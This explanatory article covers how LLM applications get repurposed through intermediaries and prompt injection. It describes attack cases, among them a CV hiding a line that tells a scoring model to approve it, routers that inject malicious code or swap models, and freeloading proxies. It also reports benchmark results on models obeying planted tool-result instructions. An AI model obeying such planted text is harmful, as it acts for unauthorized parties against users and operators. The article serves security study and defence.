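# Repurposing LLM Applications Through Prompt Injection and Intermediary Proxies

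## How an LLM application is layered and who can change its messages

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on the text so far and on its weights, the large set of numbers produced by training. Companies with commercial models mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), an address where other software can send requests and get answers.

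Many people use LLMs through applications, such as a shop's help assistant or a coding program, that other companies built on a model provider's API. Their messages may pass through several firms' systems before reaching the model. Whoever controls one of those systems can change what the model reads or what the user sees. A person who controls none of them can sometimes do this too, if their words end up in the model's input. Such changes may make the model serve a purpose that its provider, the application's owner or the user did not choose, without altering its weights.

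An *intermediary* is software between the user and the model that can read or alter messages. Wrappers, routers and relays are all intermediaries. A *wrapper* is an application that adds its own instructions and processing around each request to a provider's API, and its *operator* is the person or company that runs it. A *router* is a proxy that accepts requests at one address and forwards them to one or more model providers. A *relay* passes requests to a model through access that belongs to someone other than the user, and often resells that access.

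### One request, from the customer to the model and back

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the help page and types "Where is my package?", a question from Seldon's developer tutorial *Function calling*. The browser sends the question over an encrypted connection to the shop's server, where the wrapper runs.

The wrapper turns that one line into a much longer request. It puts the *system prompt* at the front, which contains the operator's standing instructions and might tell the model to answer only questions about orders and returns. It also adds any earlier messages in the conversation and descriptions of the tools the model may call, here a function that looks up a delivery date. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these descriptions go into the system message and count as input tokens. The shop pays for the whole request, including everything the wrapper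 adds to the customer's four words.

The application gives each message in the request a *role tag*, which marks the text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by role: OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text from tools has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. OpenAI keeps the word "system" for its own messages and calls the operator's instructions "developer" messages, but in general use, and below, the system prompt is the operator's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 revision of the *Model Spec* list no change to this ranking.

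Researchers call a model's trained preference for higher-ranked text the *instruction hierarchy*. This preference can fail. Work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, summarised by the programmer Simon Willison, indicates that models do not reliably distinguish privileged text from a user's.

The shop's server could now send the request straight to the provider, but in this example it uses a router, which lets it reach several providers with one address and one key, and puts billing in one place. Routers are common. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that one open-source template for building them has had 1.25 million pulls, or downloads of the packaged software. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), such a router checks the client's key, picks a provider account from a pool it manages,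 attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. It then streams the answer back and records how many tokens the exchange used.

At the provider, the model receives the request as a sequence of tokens. It needs an order number to look up the delivery date, so it first responds with a question, which goes back through the router and the wrapper to the customer. The customer's reply returns by the same route, and the model produces a *tool call*, a structured request for software to act, which contains the name of the delivery-date function and the order number. OpenAI's guide explains that the application, not the model, runs the function and sends the result back in a further request, after which the model writes its answer or makes another call. The wrapper therefore queries the shop's database, adds the delivery date to the conversation under the tool role, and sends the whole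 conversation again. The model writes that the package will come on Thursday, and the wrapper shows this in the shop's chat window. In total, the conversation passes through the router three times in each direction.

The layers differ in how much of this exchange they see and how much they could change.

| Layer | What it adds | What it can read | What it could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's browser | The question and the order number | The customer's own messages and the replies on display | Only what the customer sends |
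| Wrapper | System prompt, role tags, tool descriptions, tool results | The whole conversation | Any message, in either direction |
| Router | A provider account and its credential | The whole exchange between wrapper and provider | The request, the answer, any tool call, the choice of model |
| Provider | Its own system messages, if any, and the model's answer | The request as it arrives | The answer, before it leaves |
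| Delivery database | The delivery record | The order number in the lookup | Text that the model will read next |

*Response rewriting* means changing the model's answer before the user receives it. Much of it is harmless, as when a shop's software turns a tracking number into a link.

### What encryption protects

Every connection in the example would normally use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages. TLS stops an eavesdropper on the network from reading data between two machines, or from changing it unnoticed. But it protects only one hop, and the receiving machine must decrypt the message to do its work. TLS does not control what that machine does next. A router, as Xie and colleagues describe it, ends the client's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider. Between the two sessions, the whole exchange is in plain text, including tool results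 and any passwords or keys in the messages.

If the router changed Thursday to Friday, both connections would remain valid, and the shop's server could not detect the change. A provider could in principle sign each answer so that the client could check it, but *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. A request may also pass through more than one router. Help Net Security's article on the study, *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, notes that the client typically chooses only the first router and cannot see the rest of the route.

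The model is no better able to notice changes to its messages. The Model Spec explains that a developer can send it any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. The model also cannot know whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or how its inputs and outputs relate to what that person sees.

### Four positions an attacker can hold

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers into seven types by what they can reach. The types include operators and people who write outside content, but there is no separate type for a business that only forwards traffic. For applications that people reach through intermediaries, that business should be listed separately, and so should an outsider who builds a service on top of someone else's application.

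An operator writes the wrapper and therefore controls what the model reads and what the user sees. Providers intend operators to have most of this power. OpenAI's models are supposed to obey a developer's instructions unless these conflict with OpenAI's own, and the company says it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that overly restrictive developers will lose out in an open market. An operator becomes an attacker by using that latitude to harm the application's users or break the provider's terms. For example, a shop could instruct its assistant to say that late parcels do not qualify for a refund when they do. The customer loses the refund and usually cannot see the instruction. The provider is also a victim if the operator breaks its terms.

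A third party that runs a router handles every message between the application and the model, though it wrote neither. It can copy secrets, change answers or send requests to a cheaper model than the one its client paid for. How much this harms the application's operator and users depends on the tools the application can call. A false delivery date is a nuisance, but a coding assistant's tool calls run on the programmer's machine with the programmer's authority, as Xie and colleagues point out, so a single altered command can be enough to give an attacker control of the machine. Liu and colleagues examined 428 routers and found nine injecting malicious code. Relays also sit between the application and the model. Some are *shadow APIs*, which sell access under an official model's name without documenting which model they forward requests to.

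An outsider can get text into the model's input without controlling any software on the path. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways this can happen: an application retrieves a web page that contains the text, an assistant processes an email, or a user copies a passage from a hostile site into the chat. In the shop, the text might arrive in a courier's free-text note in the delivery record. This harms the user whose assistant acts on the planted text and the operator whose systems carry out the action. A customer who types such text into the chat window also needs no control over the software, but in that case the customer is the attacker and the operator is the likely victim.

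The remaining position is that of an outsider who puts a proxy in front of someone else's application. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) first describes how such an application normally works. A user signs in and receives a session token, which accompanies each later request. The server checks the token, identifies the account, looks up its permissions and limits, passes the request to the model and charges the use to that account. The proxy gets answers through this same channel and offers them to other programs through its own API. Individual requests may pass authentication because the accounts behind them can be genuine.

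Chipotlai Max, a project that Hou and colleagues cite, turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a backend for coding tools. They call it "LLM service freeloading" when a project repackages free access against the provider's conditions, and they found 513 open-source projects that do it. The operator or the provider may end up paying for the computing, or the account owner may if the proxy uses stolen credentials. The proxy's customers also take a risk, because they have put a stranger's intermediary, with all the powers of a router, between themselves and the model.

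### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

*Prompt injection* is text from a source without authority that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is direct when the attacker enters the text into the application, and indirect when the text arrives in material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

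Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart and never execute the data. David C argues that an LLM has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, or mark the untrusted part, and both make an attack less likely without ruling it out. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security engineer's term for a privileged program that acts on behalf of someone who lacks its privileges. He advises limiting the damage a confused model can do. In the shop, for example, a lookup function could return only the signed-in customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplies.

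A *jailbreak* gets a model to break its provider's safety rules, typically by producing content that the provider trained it to refuse. People often use the term interchangeably with *prompt injection*, but Willison (2024), who named prompt injection, has objected to this. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection exploits the joining of untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. By his definition, there is no prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are joined. A taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology instead put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. Natanzi and Tang separate the two but allow that a jailbreak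 can be a subclass of prompt injection, or its goal.

The distinction matters here because much repurposing doesn't break a provider's safety rules. Getting a restaurant's chatbot to write ordinary code is not a jailbreak, and it is a prompt injection only if the operator had told the model to stick to food. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop an operator from writing slanted instructions or a router from rewriting an answer, because the operator is authorized to instruct the model and the router acts after the model has finished.

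Public evidence on the four positions comes in several kinds, each suited to different questions. Formal theory can prove that a fixed model could perform a new task through its inputs alone, but it cannot show how often anyone makes one do so. Controlled experiments report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Two such rates are comparable only if they count the same unit. The results of tests of defences depend heavily on whether the attacks are *adaptive*, meaning that the attacker revises them in response to the defence, or come from a fixed list. Measurements of live routers and resellers record what those services did with researchers' traffic, but they cover only the services sampled at the time. Some audits of resellers also rely on *model fingerprinting*, which infers from patterns in the replies which model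 wrote them, so their evidence about the model is indirect. Surveys map the known attacks, and case reports can establish that a particular attack happened, but neither is a good guide to how common an attack is.

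## What it means to repurpose a model without changing its weights

The formal theory of repurposing began with image classifiers, some years before chatbots became common. Attacks on these models usually aimed to cause a mistake, such as labeling a slightly altered photograph of a cat as a computer. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) instead described attacks that make a model perform a task the attacker chose, without the attacker having to work out the right answer for each input. In this method, called *adversarial reprogramming*, the attacker transforms the model's inputs and reinterprets its outputs without changing its weights.

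Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, write the idea in one line. Let F be the task the model already performs and G the task the attacker wants. The attacker looks for an input map, h_in, which turns each input of the new task into something the model accepts, and an output map, h_out, which turns the model's answer into an answer to the new task, so that

G(x) ≈ h_out(F(h_in(x)))

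for the inputs x of the new task. The weights inside F stay as they were. Both maps should also be cheap to run, because an attacker whose h_in solved the task by itself would have no use for the model.

### Counting squares with an image classifier

Elsayed and colleagues worked with six networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. One of their new tasks was to count the white squares, from one to ten, in a tiny image 36 pixels wide. Their h_in put the tiny image in the middle of a larger one, 299 pixels wide, and filled the border with a pattern of coloured pixels. This pattern, which they call the adversarial program, was the same for every image. They trained the pattern and kept the network's weights unchanged, but the training required access to those weights.

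Their h_out was a fixed table that mapped the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The labels have nothing to do with counting, but the mapping works as long as the attacker reads them consistently. On 100,000 sampled images, the six networks' accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 99.99%.

Accuracy was lower on harder tasks. The networks recognised 95.0% to 97.5% of handwritten digits in images not used in training, but only 59% to 69% of small colour photographs in ten categories. Shuffling the digits' pixels, which left no recognisable picture, made almost no difference to accuracy, so the new task does not have to resemble the old one.

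A border can have this effect only because the networks are nonlinear. If a model just added up its pixels, each multiplied by a weight, the border would add a fixed amount to each label's score, whatever the squares showed. That might push the model towards one label, but it could not change how the model handled the squares. In a deep network the border and the squares interact, so the border can change how the network processes them.

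Once the attacker has the border, they only have to paste in an image and look up a label, and the target network does nearly all the computing. Elsayed and colleagues therefore named theft of computing as the most direct misuse. In their example, an attacker uses a photo service's classifier to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated sign-ups. They also warned of tasks that break a provider's ethical rules. The freeloading projects that Hou and colleagues counted similarly take computing from chatbots, but with ordinary requests instead of a trained border.

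### Text classifiers and untrained networks

An attacker can change a pixel's colour slightly but cannot make a similarly small change to a word. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses an input map that replaces each token of the new task with one from the target model's vocabulary, based on a window of five tokens. In one experiment, the target model classified questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number, and the new task was to classify surnames by language of origin. The answer "human" stood for Portuguese, and the map turned Portuguese surnames into nonsense strings that often contained the word "who".

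This surname attack reached 97.0% to 99.7% accuracy on three types of network when the attacker had access to the weights, and 81.0% to 93.5% when the attacker could see only the classifier's output labels. The second case is closer to the access that a customer of a commercial model has, although Neekhara and colleagues assumed that the attacker also knew the model's vocabulary.

They also checked whether the token swapping alone could solve the task. A one-layer network with the same five-token window, trained directly on the surnames, got only 71.5% right, so the attack must have used something in the target, most likely what it had learned in training. When Elsayed and colleagues tried their digit task on six networks with random, untrained weights, five reached between 10% and 45% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. Most of Neekhara and colleagues' untrained text classifiers also performed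 poorly.

Englert and Lazić showed that training is not always necessary. Their proof concerns small two-layer networks with random weights and a simple task with two classes, each a pattern of pluses and minuses in which some signs have flipped at random. If the network is no wider than its number of inputs, and the task meets some conditions on difficulty, then an adversarial program exists whose expected accuracy approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows. The program works by turning down the units that push the answer the wrong way for the new task and leaving the helpful ones alone.

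Englert and Lazić tested the idea on six full-size image networks with random weights, after adjusting the layers that keep signals at a sensible scale. At one setting the networks recognised between 72.0% and 91.8% of handwritten digits, so much of the earlier failure may have come from bad scaling. They also proved that, for two-layer networks, very long training on certain cleanly separated data can leave every possible program no better than guessing at some new tasks. Training can therefore remove a model's capacity for repurposing, though the proof covers networks far simpler than an LLM.

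### From trained borders to plain instructions

Giving an LLM an instruction also makes a fixed model do a new task. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) groups both methods with *prompt tuning*, in which a developer trains a few vectors and feeds them to the model alongside the user's text. It describes all of these methods as O(f(I(x, c))), where f is the fixed model, I changes the input, O translates the output, and c is any context that guides the change, such as a task description or worked examples. This adds context to the earlier formula and allows interventions inside the model as well as at its input.

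| Method | What goes in | Where it enters | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reprogramming | A trained pattern | The raw input, or the vectors that represent it | A label table or a linear map translates it |
| Prompt tuning | Trained vectors that need not match any words | Those vectors, or deeper layers | Nothing, a fixed rule, or a trained final layer |
| Plain instructions | Text or examples that a person wrote | The raw input | Nothing, or a fixed rule that extracts the answer |

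The last row is the relevant one for wrappers and intermediaries because a commercial API customer cannot access the model's inner layers, and a plain instruction requires neither that access nor any training. The framework classifies methods well, but it doesn't predict which models can be repurposed for which tasks, a gap that Ye and colleagues list as an open problem.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Ask, and it shall be given* that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt, without any change to its weights. The prompt encodes a small program, and the transformer executes it one step at a time, writing out each step. A separate function then reads the answer off the end, much as h_out does. But Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer for the purpose and assumed exact arithmetic,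 so the theorem does not cover commercial models.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers to within a chosen error if the prompt's length grows only polynomially with the length of the answers. They also proved that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the answer's later parts. A prompt that is far too long leaves the question with little effect on the answer, so the model becomes almost as likely to give the same answer to a different question of equal length with the same last token. Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) reports a related limit, that the number of separate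 items a transformer can memorise through prompt tuning grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

Yu and colleagues explain that their result does not contradict the earlier theorem by Qiu and colleagues, because that theorem concerns a specially constructed transformer. The two groups also measure success differently. Qiu and colleagues let the model write out its working first, while Yu and colleagues score the probability of the exact answer. Neither result is very relevant to everyday repurposing, because the attacker rarely needs an arbitrary function. Someone who wants free code from a restaurant's chatbot, for example, is asking for something the underlying model already does well.

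### The same scheme in a wrapper

Suppose a shop sells kettles under its own names, while the supplier's catalogue lists them by code. For every request, the input map of the shop's wrapper puts the catalogue and an instruction to answer in two plain sentences in front of the customer's question. The output map then replaces the codes in the reply with the shop's names. When a customer asks which kettle is quietest, the model replies that the TK-40 is, and the customer sees "Harbour kettle" instead of "TK-40". Here G is a help desk with the shop's own style and product names, and no model was trained for that role. Because an LLM usually picks its tokens partly at random, F gives a range of possible replies, and the approximation in the formula has to hold for most of them.

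The two maps depend on the model to different degrees. If the model ignores the style instruction, the customer gets a long answer, but the kettle will still have the right name because ordinary software changes the name after the model has finished.

An attacker can change G by altering any of the three parts of the formula. They can change the input, as an outsider does with planted text and an operator can do with a poisoned system prompt. They can rewrite the response if they control software on the return path, such as a router. They can also replace the model F with another, as a relay might.

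Of the three routes, only changing the input depends on the model's compliance. A provider that trains its model to ignore planted instructions changes F, which can stop an attacker who has to work through F. This training does not prevent response rewriting, or substitution, in which the trained model never receives the request. It therefore helps most against outsiders who can only plant text. A dishonest router can still use the other two routes if the model resists planted instructions.

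Training may not prevent even repurposing through the input. Elsayed and colleagues tried their digit task on a network that had gone through adversarial training, then a common defence against small malicious changes to images. The network reached 97.52% accuracy, against 97.53% for the ordinary version. That defence targeted a different attack, so the result doesn't show how well the training that LLMs get today would work. A more basic difficulty is that a model can respond correctly to an input that has been altered. In a pilot study, *DICE* (2026) altered the facts that reached a judgment service, the question put to it, or the handling of its output. The application's final decisions were wrong even when the service's answers were authentic and correct for what it had received. If an intermediary changes a delivery date before the model reads it, the model will report the false date,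 and there is no suspicious instruction for it to refuse.

The checks that worked in *DICE* were outside the model. They tied each fact to its source, the meaning of each answer to the intended action, and the evidence to the current request. Each check stopped the alteration it was meant for, though such a pilot cannot show how often these alterations occur in real software.

### Why authority is the test of an attack

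An ImageNet classifier was designed for one task, so anyone who made it count squares was working around that design. LLMs are different because providers build them to take new tasks from text, and that is much of what their customers pay for. An LLM may follow a shop's style instruction and one planted by a stranger in the same way. Repurposing is an attack only when the person doing it lacks the authority to do so, since every legitimate wrapper also steers a fixed model through its input.

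Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the source of an instruction helps determine whether it is an attack on an agent (an LLM that acts through tools). An instruction to delete a certain file is routine when it comes from the user who asked for a clean-up, but the same words are an attack when they come from a web page. The researchers criticise an earlier definition that counted any prompt inside a data input as an injection, since some of those prompts come from people entitled to give them. Under their own definition, an indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions from an unauthorized source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A direct prompt injection occurs when an authorized user's prompt conflicts with the task set by a higher-ranking instruction.

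People can also lend their authority to outside text. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) describes a defence that marks such text as data but still allows the model to follow the steps in a document when the developer has told it to. Those steps then run, in the paper's words, "with the developer's authority". If strangers can edit the document, the developer has made a mistake by delegating to it, but the model has correctly followed the developer's instruction.

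Outside text can be an injection without containing a command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In one of the paper's cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorizes $899.99. The buyer submits evidence claiming that $1,074.99 is due. Whether the buyer just asserts the higher figure or cites a false policy to support it, the claim is an injection, because the user gave the order record authority over the amount. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false claim of damage would not be an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

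*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent may learn from a trusted directory that Alice is the partner contact who should receive a file. But an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in Bob as well would add a new disclosure, which the document has no authority to approve. Both texts are relevant to the task, so checking for relevance would not distinguish them.

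The test can be hard to apply. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 111 draft cases independently. The pair agreed 92.8% of the time on whether the attacker controlled the text and knew enough to write it, and 98.2% on whether believing it would do harm. They agreed only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled who had authority over the decision, even though the cases were designed to make that clear. Real requests seldom name the authority for each decision. Siu and colleagues specify the information a system would need, including which input caused an action, where that input came from and what goal the user had authorized, and they accept that perfect ways of obtaining it may not exist. *Conflux* (2026) proposes a defence that records who stands behind each input and checks whether everyone who influenced an action has permission for it, without judging the text itself.

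Whether a change is legitimate depends on who authorized it, even when nobody injects anything. The shop may replace "TK-40" with "Harbour kettle" because the help desk is its own. A router that used the same few lines of code to replace the shop's kettle with a competitor's would be attacking the shop. Similarly, a seller may send a client's request to a cheaper model if the client has agreed to it, but doing so after promising a different model is fraud.

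Several parties hold authority at once, and *Prompt Governance?* (2026) points out that they do not see each other's constraints in full. A person can have permission from one party and not from another. Permission to chat with a restaurant's assistant does not entitle a customer to resell its answers through a proxy. An operator that tells an assistant to deny valid refunds is a harder case. The operator has the right to instruct the model but not to mislead the customer, and the role tag on the instruction records only the operator's rank.

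## Experiments on whether models keep instructions apart from data

An instruction's authority depends on who gave it, but the model receives only the words and the role tag the application attached to them. An operator who writes "answer only questions about orders" in a system prompt relies on the model to give that text more weight than anything a customer or a web page adds later. Researchers have tested how well models do this by recording which instructions the models follow and, where the weights are available, examining how the models represent the text internally.

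### Why a system prompt is not a security boundary

An application sends its messages as separate items, but the serving software joins them into one sequence of tokens before the model receives them, with special markers where one role ends and another begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a single stream that contains the system prompt, the user's questions, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning.

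The model then looks up each token in a table that gives it an *embedding*, a list of numbers. In a standard model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a system prompt as in a stranger's email. Later layers can use the markers and the surrounding text to identify which passage the word belongs to, but how well they do this depends on training. If they get it wrong, nothing else in the model stops it from acting on the word.

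Like databases, ordinary computers can keep commands apart from data. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out that modern processors can mark regions of memory as not executable, and that the major operating systems adopted this protection more than 20 years ago. They show what can happen without such protection in a simulated email client built on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. The system prompt told the model never to act on requests in emails, and the user asked for a summary. One of the emails, about a team event, asked the reader to send back a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends email. The email was not an attack, but the model acted on a request that the sender had meant for a person.

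### A score for separation

Zverev and colleagues turned this weakness into a number. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction s and some data d, which returns a probability distribution over replies. Their test adds a *probe* x, a short extra request, once to the data and once to the instruction:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much the two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that just joined its two inputs would give the same replies in both cases and score zero. If a model carried out the probe only when it was part of the instruction, the distributions would differ a lot and the score would be high.

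Nobody can compute this exactly for an LLM, because there are too many possible replies and some providers do not reveal the probabilities of those replies. The practical version checks the reply for a *witness*, a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the probe and very unlikely otherwise. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder", a word that a sentiment analysis of that passage would be very unlikely to contain.

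Among the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction, the empirical score is the share where it does not appear when the probe is in the data. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 probes when they are in the instruction, and still answers 600 of those 900 when they are in the data. Its empirical score is 300 out of 900, or one third. The utility score, here 900 out of 1,000, shows whether the model follows simple requests at all.

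None of the models that Zverev and colleagues tested achieved high separation on a dataset of 9,160 such examples. More careful prompts and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) either made little difference or made the models less useful. The probes are harmless questions in a single exchange, so the score measures a weakness attackers could use but doesn't estimate how often they would succeed.

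Models also make the opposite mistake and treat a user's own words as data. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which the user pasted a text and then typed a casual remark on the next line. In one task, the user remarked, "I barely slept last night", and DeepSeek V4 Pro added a sleepless night to the edited post. Such remarks ended up in the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases, depending on the model. Among the three closed frontier models, the rate was 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 32.0% for GPT-5.6-sol.

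A blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the error rate in any model, but explicit markers around the pasted text significantly reduced it in 19 of the 20. With the markers, the rate fell to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers reduced all three rates to zero. A wrapper that knows which text the user pasted can therefore prevent much of this confusion by marking that text, at least when nobody is trying to imitate the markers.

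### Position, role and label

Unlike a user's message, a system prompt comes first, carries the system role, and reads like a policy. If researchers only compare system prompts with user messages, they cannot tell which of these properties had no effect when a model ignores the system prompt.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) introduces a benchmark called WhoWins that varies these properties separately while keeping the text fixed. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together. The tasks are to choose a tool, choose where to write a file, format some output, put three steps in order, or decide whether to refuse a restricted action. The instructions can come from the operator, a repository's configuration file, the user, a tool result or a saved note from an earlier session.

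In one scenario, each of the five sources specifies a different capitalisation style for the output's field names. For example, the operator's instruction specifies camelCase, and the tool result specifies capitals with underscores. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which ranks lowest in the usual hierarchy. Because the styles are distinct, ordinary code could score every reply without another model as judge.

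The researchers ran 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The models had between 0.6 billion and 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with and without a reasoning step before the answer, which made 26 configurations and 1,887,356 scored replies. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are shares of the replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

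| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two conflicting lines wins, both in one message | 72.4–90.3% | 79.6–94.7% | 75.1–76.3% |
| First of the same two lines wins, in separate messages | 25.0–48.5% | 23.0–62.7% | 53.2–53.4% |
| Operator's line, sent first, wins against a later line | 6.1–17.4% | 11.7–41.5% | 62.9–75.7% |
| Loss in tool and file tasks from using the system role in place of a labelled user message | 6.4–48.8 points | 8.7–29.6 points | 11.0–14.2 points |

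The order of instructions within a message affected every model. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, models usually followed the first. When the same instructions arrived in separate messages, the share of responses following the first fell by 20.0 to 60.7 percentage points, and models followed the later instruction more often than the first in 16 of the 26 configurations. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message can therefore give the opposite result from an application that sends them separately.

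On the Qwen models, the operator's line lost most of its conflicts with anything that came later. This is partly because these models favour later messages in general, but on Qwen 3 the operator's line did worse than an early line from a user, a tool or a saved note. On gpt-oss, the operator's line won most conflicts. This fits OpenAI's training of gpt-oss to rank developer messages, which carry the operator's text, above user messages. Counting replies that took no action lowers the operator's win rate to 51.0% on gpt-oss-120b and 34.6% on gpt-oss-20b.

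Laddha and colleagues then sent the same operator policy in two ways, once in the system message and once in a user message that labeled it as the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message, in all 26 configurations. Wrong choices do the most damage in these tasks because the model is taking actions. The message's role may not be the cause, however, because the chat formats of all three model families also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message. The policy therefore sat beside those descriptions in one case and after them in the other. In formatting tasks, which had no task tools, the drop did not appear in any configuration.

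An operator might respond by repeating the policy at the end of the conversation. On Qwen 3, moving the policy there raised its win rate by 19.8 to 48.2 points, but it won more than half the time in only three of ten configurations. On gpt-oss, a developer message sent last won nearly 88% of the time. But text that an outsider plants in a tool result also tends to arrive late, so a model that favours recent messages also favours the planted text.

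Stating the priorities explicitly helped some models but did not make them reliable. With a numbered priority on each instruction and reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 95.4% of replies that chose an option, up from 75.7% without reasoning. But the data ruled out that any configuration kept even two priority levels in order in 95% of all usable replies. Users would usually not learn that a conflict had occurred, because at most 2.9% of replies in any configuration mentioned the conflict or hedged.

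Pairwise tests also did not fully predict the outcomes of conflicts among three or five sources. Predictions for these larger conflicts improved in every configuration when they included the task's position in the conversation, so a ranking of sources alone omits a factor that affects the outcome.

WhoWins is carefully controlled, but its conversations are artificial. Claude agents wrote the instructions, which are all in English and mostly one line long, and the authors reviewed them. Only 50 scenarios have a version with realistic surrounding text. The comparison between model families is also weaker than the comparisons within a family, because gpt-oss and Qwen differ in training, chat format and the software that ran them.

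### Closed models and persistent users

Researchers can test the behaviour of closed models through their APIs, even though only the provider holds the weights. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 19 closed and 13 open-weight configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asked the model to break a rule in the system prompt, and in others, a tool result contained an instruction the user had not authorized. A model passed if it kept to the higher-ranking requirement, whether or not it finished the whole task.

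On average, models passed 84.6% of tests with a conflict between system and user, but only 69.6% of those with a conflict between user and tool. They passed over 96% of control tests without a conflict, so they could generally do the tasks. Closed models averaged 88.7% on system-user conflicts and 79.3% on user-tool conflicts, while open-weight models averaged 78.6% and 55.5%.

Individual models departed from these averages in both directions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in a tool result and scored 93.1% on conflicts with users, while GPT 5.4 scored 97.2% against tool results and 98.3% against users. Two other closed models did worse against tool results: Grok 4.20 scored 61.2%, despite scoring 92.7% against users, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 32.6%. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B averaged above 93% on both. An operator therefore cannot infer a model's behaviour from whether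 its weights are public, or assume that a model that obeys its system prompt will also resist planted text.

Resistance also varied with the type of planted instruction. Models resisted instructions to disclose information 80.3% of the time, but instructions to change the language or format of the answer only 49.8% of the time. Format changes can also cause trouble for a wrapper whose software reads the model's output, though a provider might reasonably put more training into preventing leaks than into preventing answers in the wrong language.

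Firmer wording in the system prompt raised average compliance with it from 78.3% to 93.2% when users gave conflicting instructions. When the conflicting instructions came from tool results, a detailed warning about those results raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. The warning hardly helped the weakest model, Qwen 3 235B, which resisted 5.4% of instructions in tool results without it and 5.5% with it.

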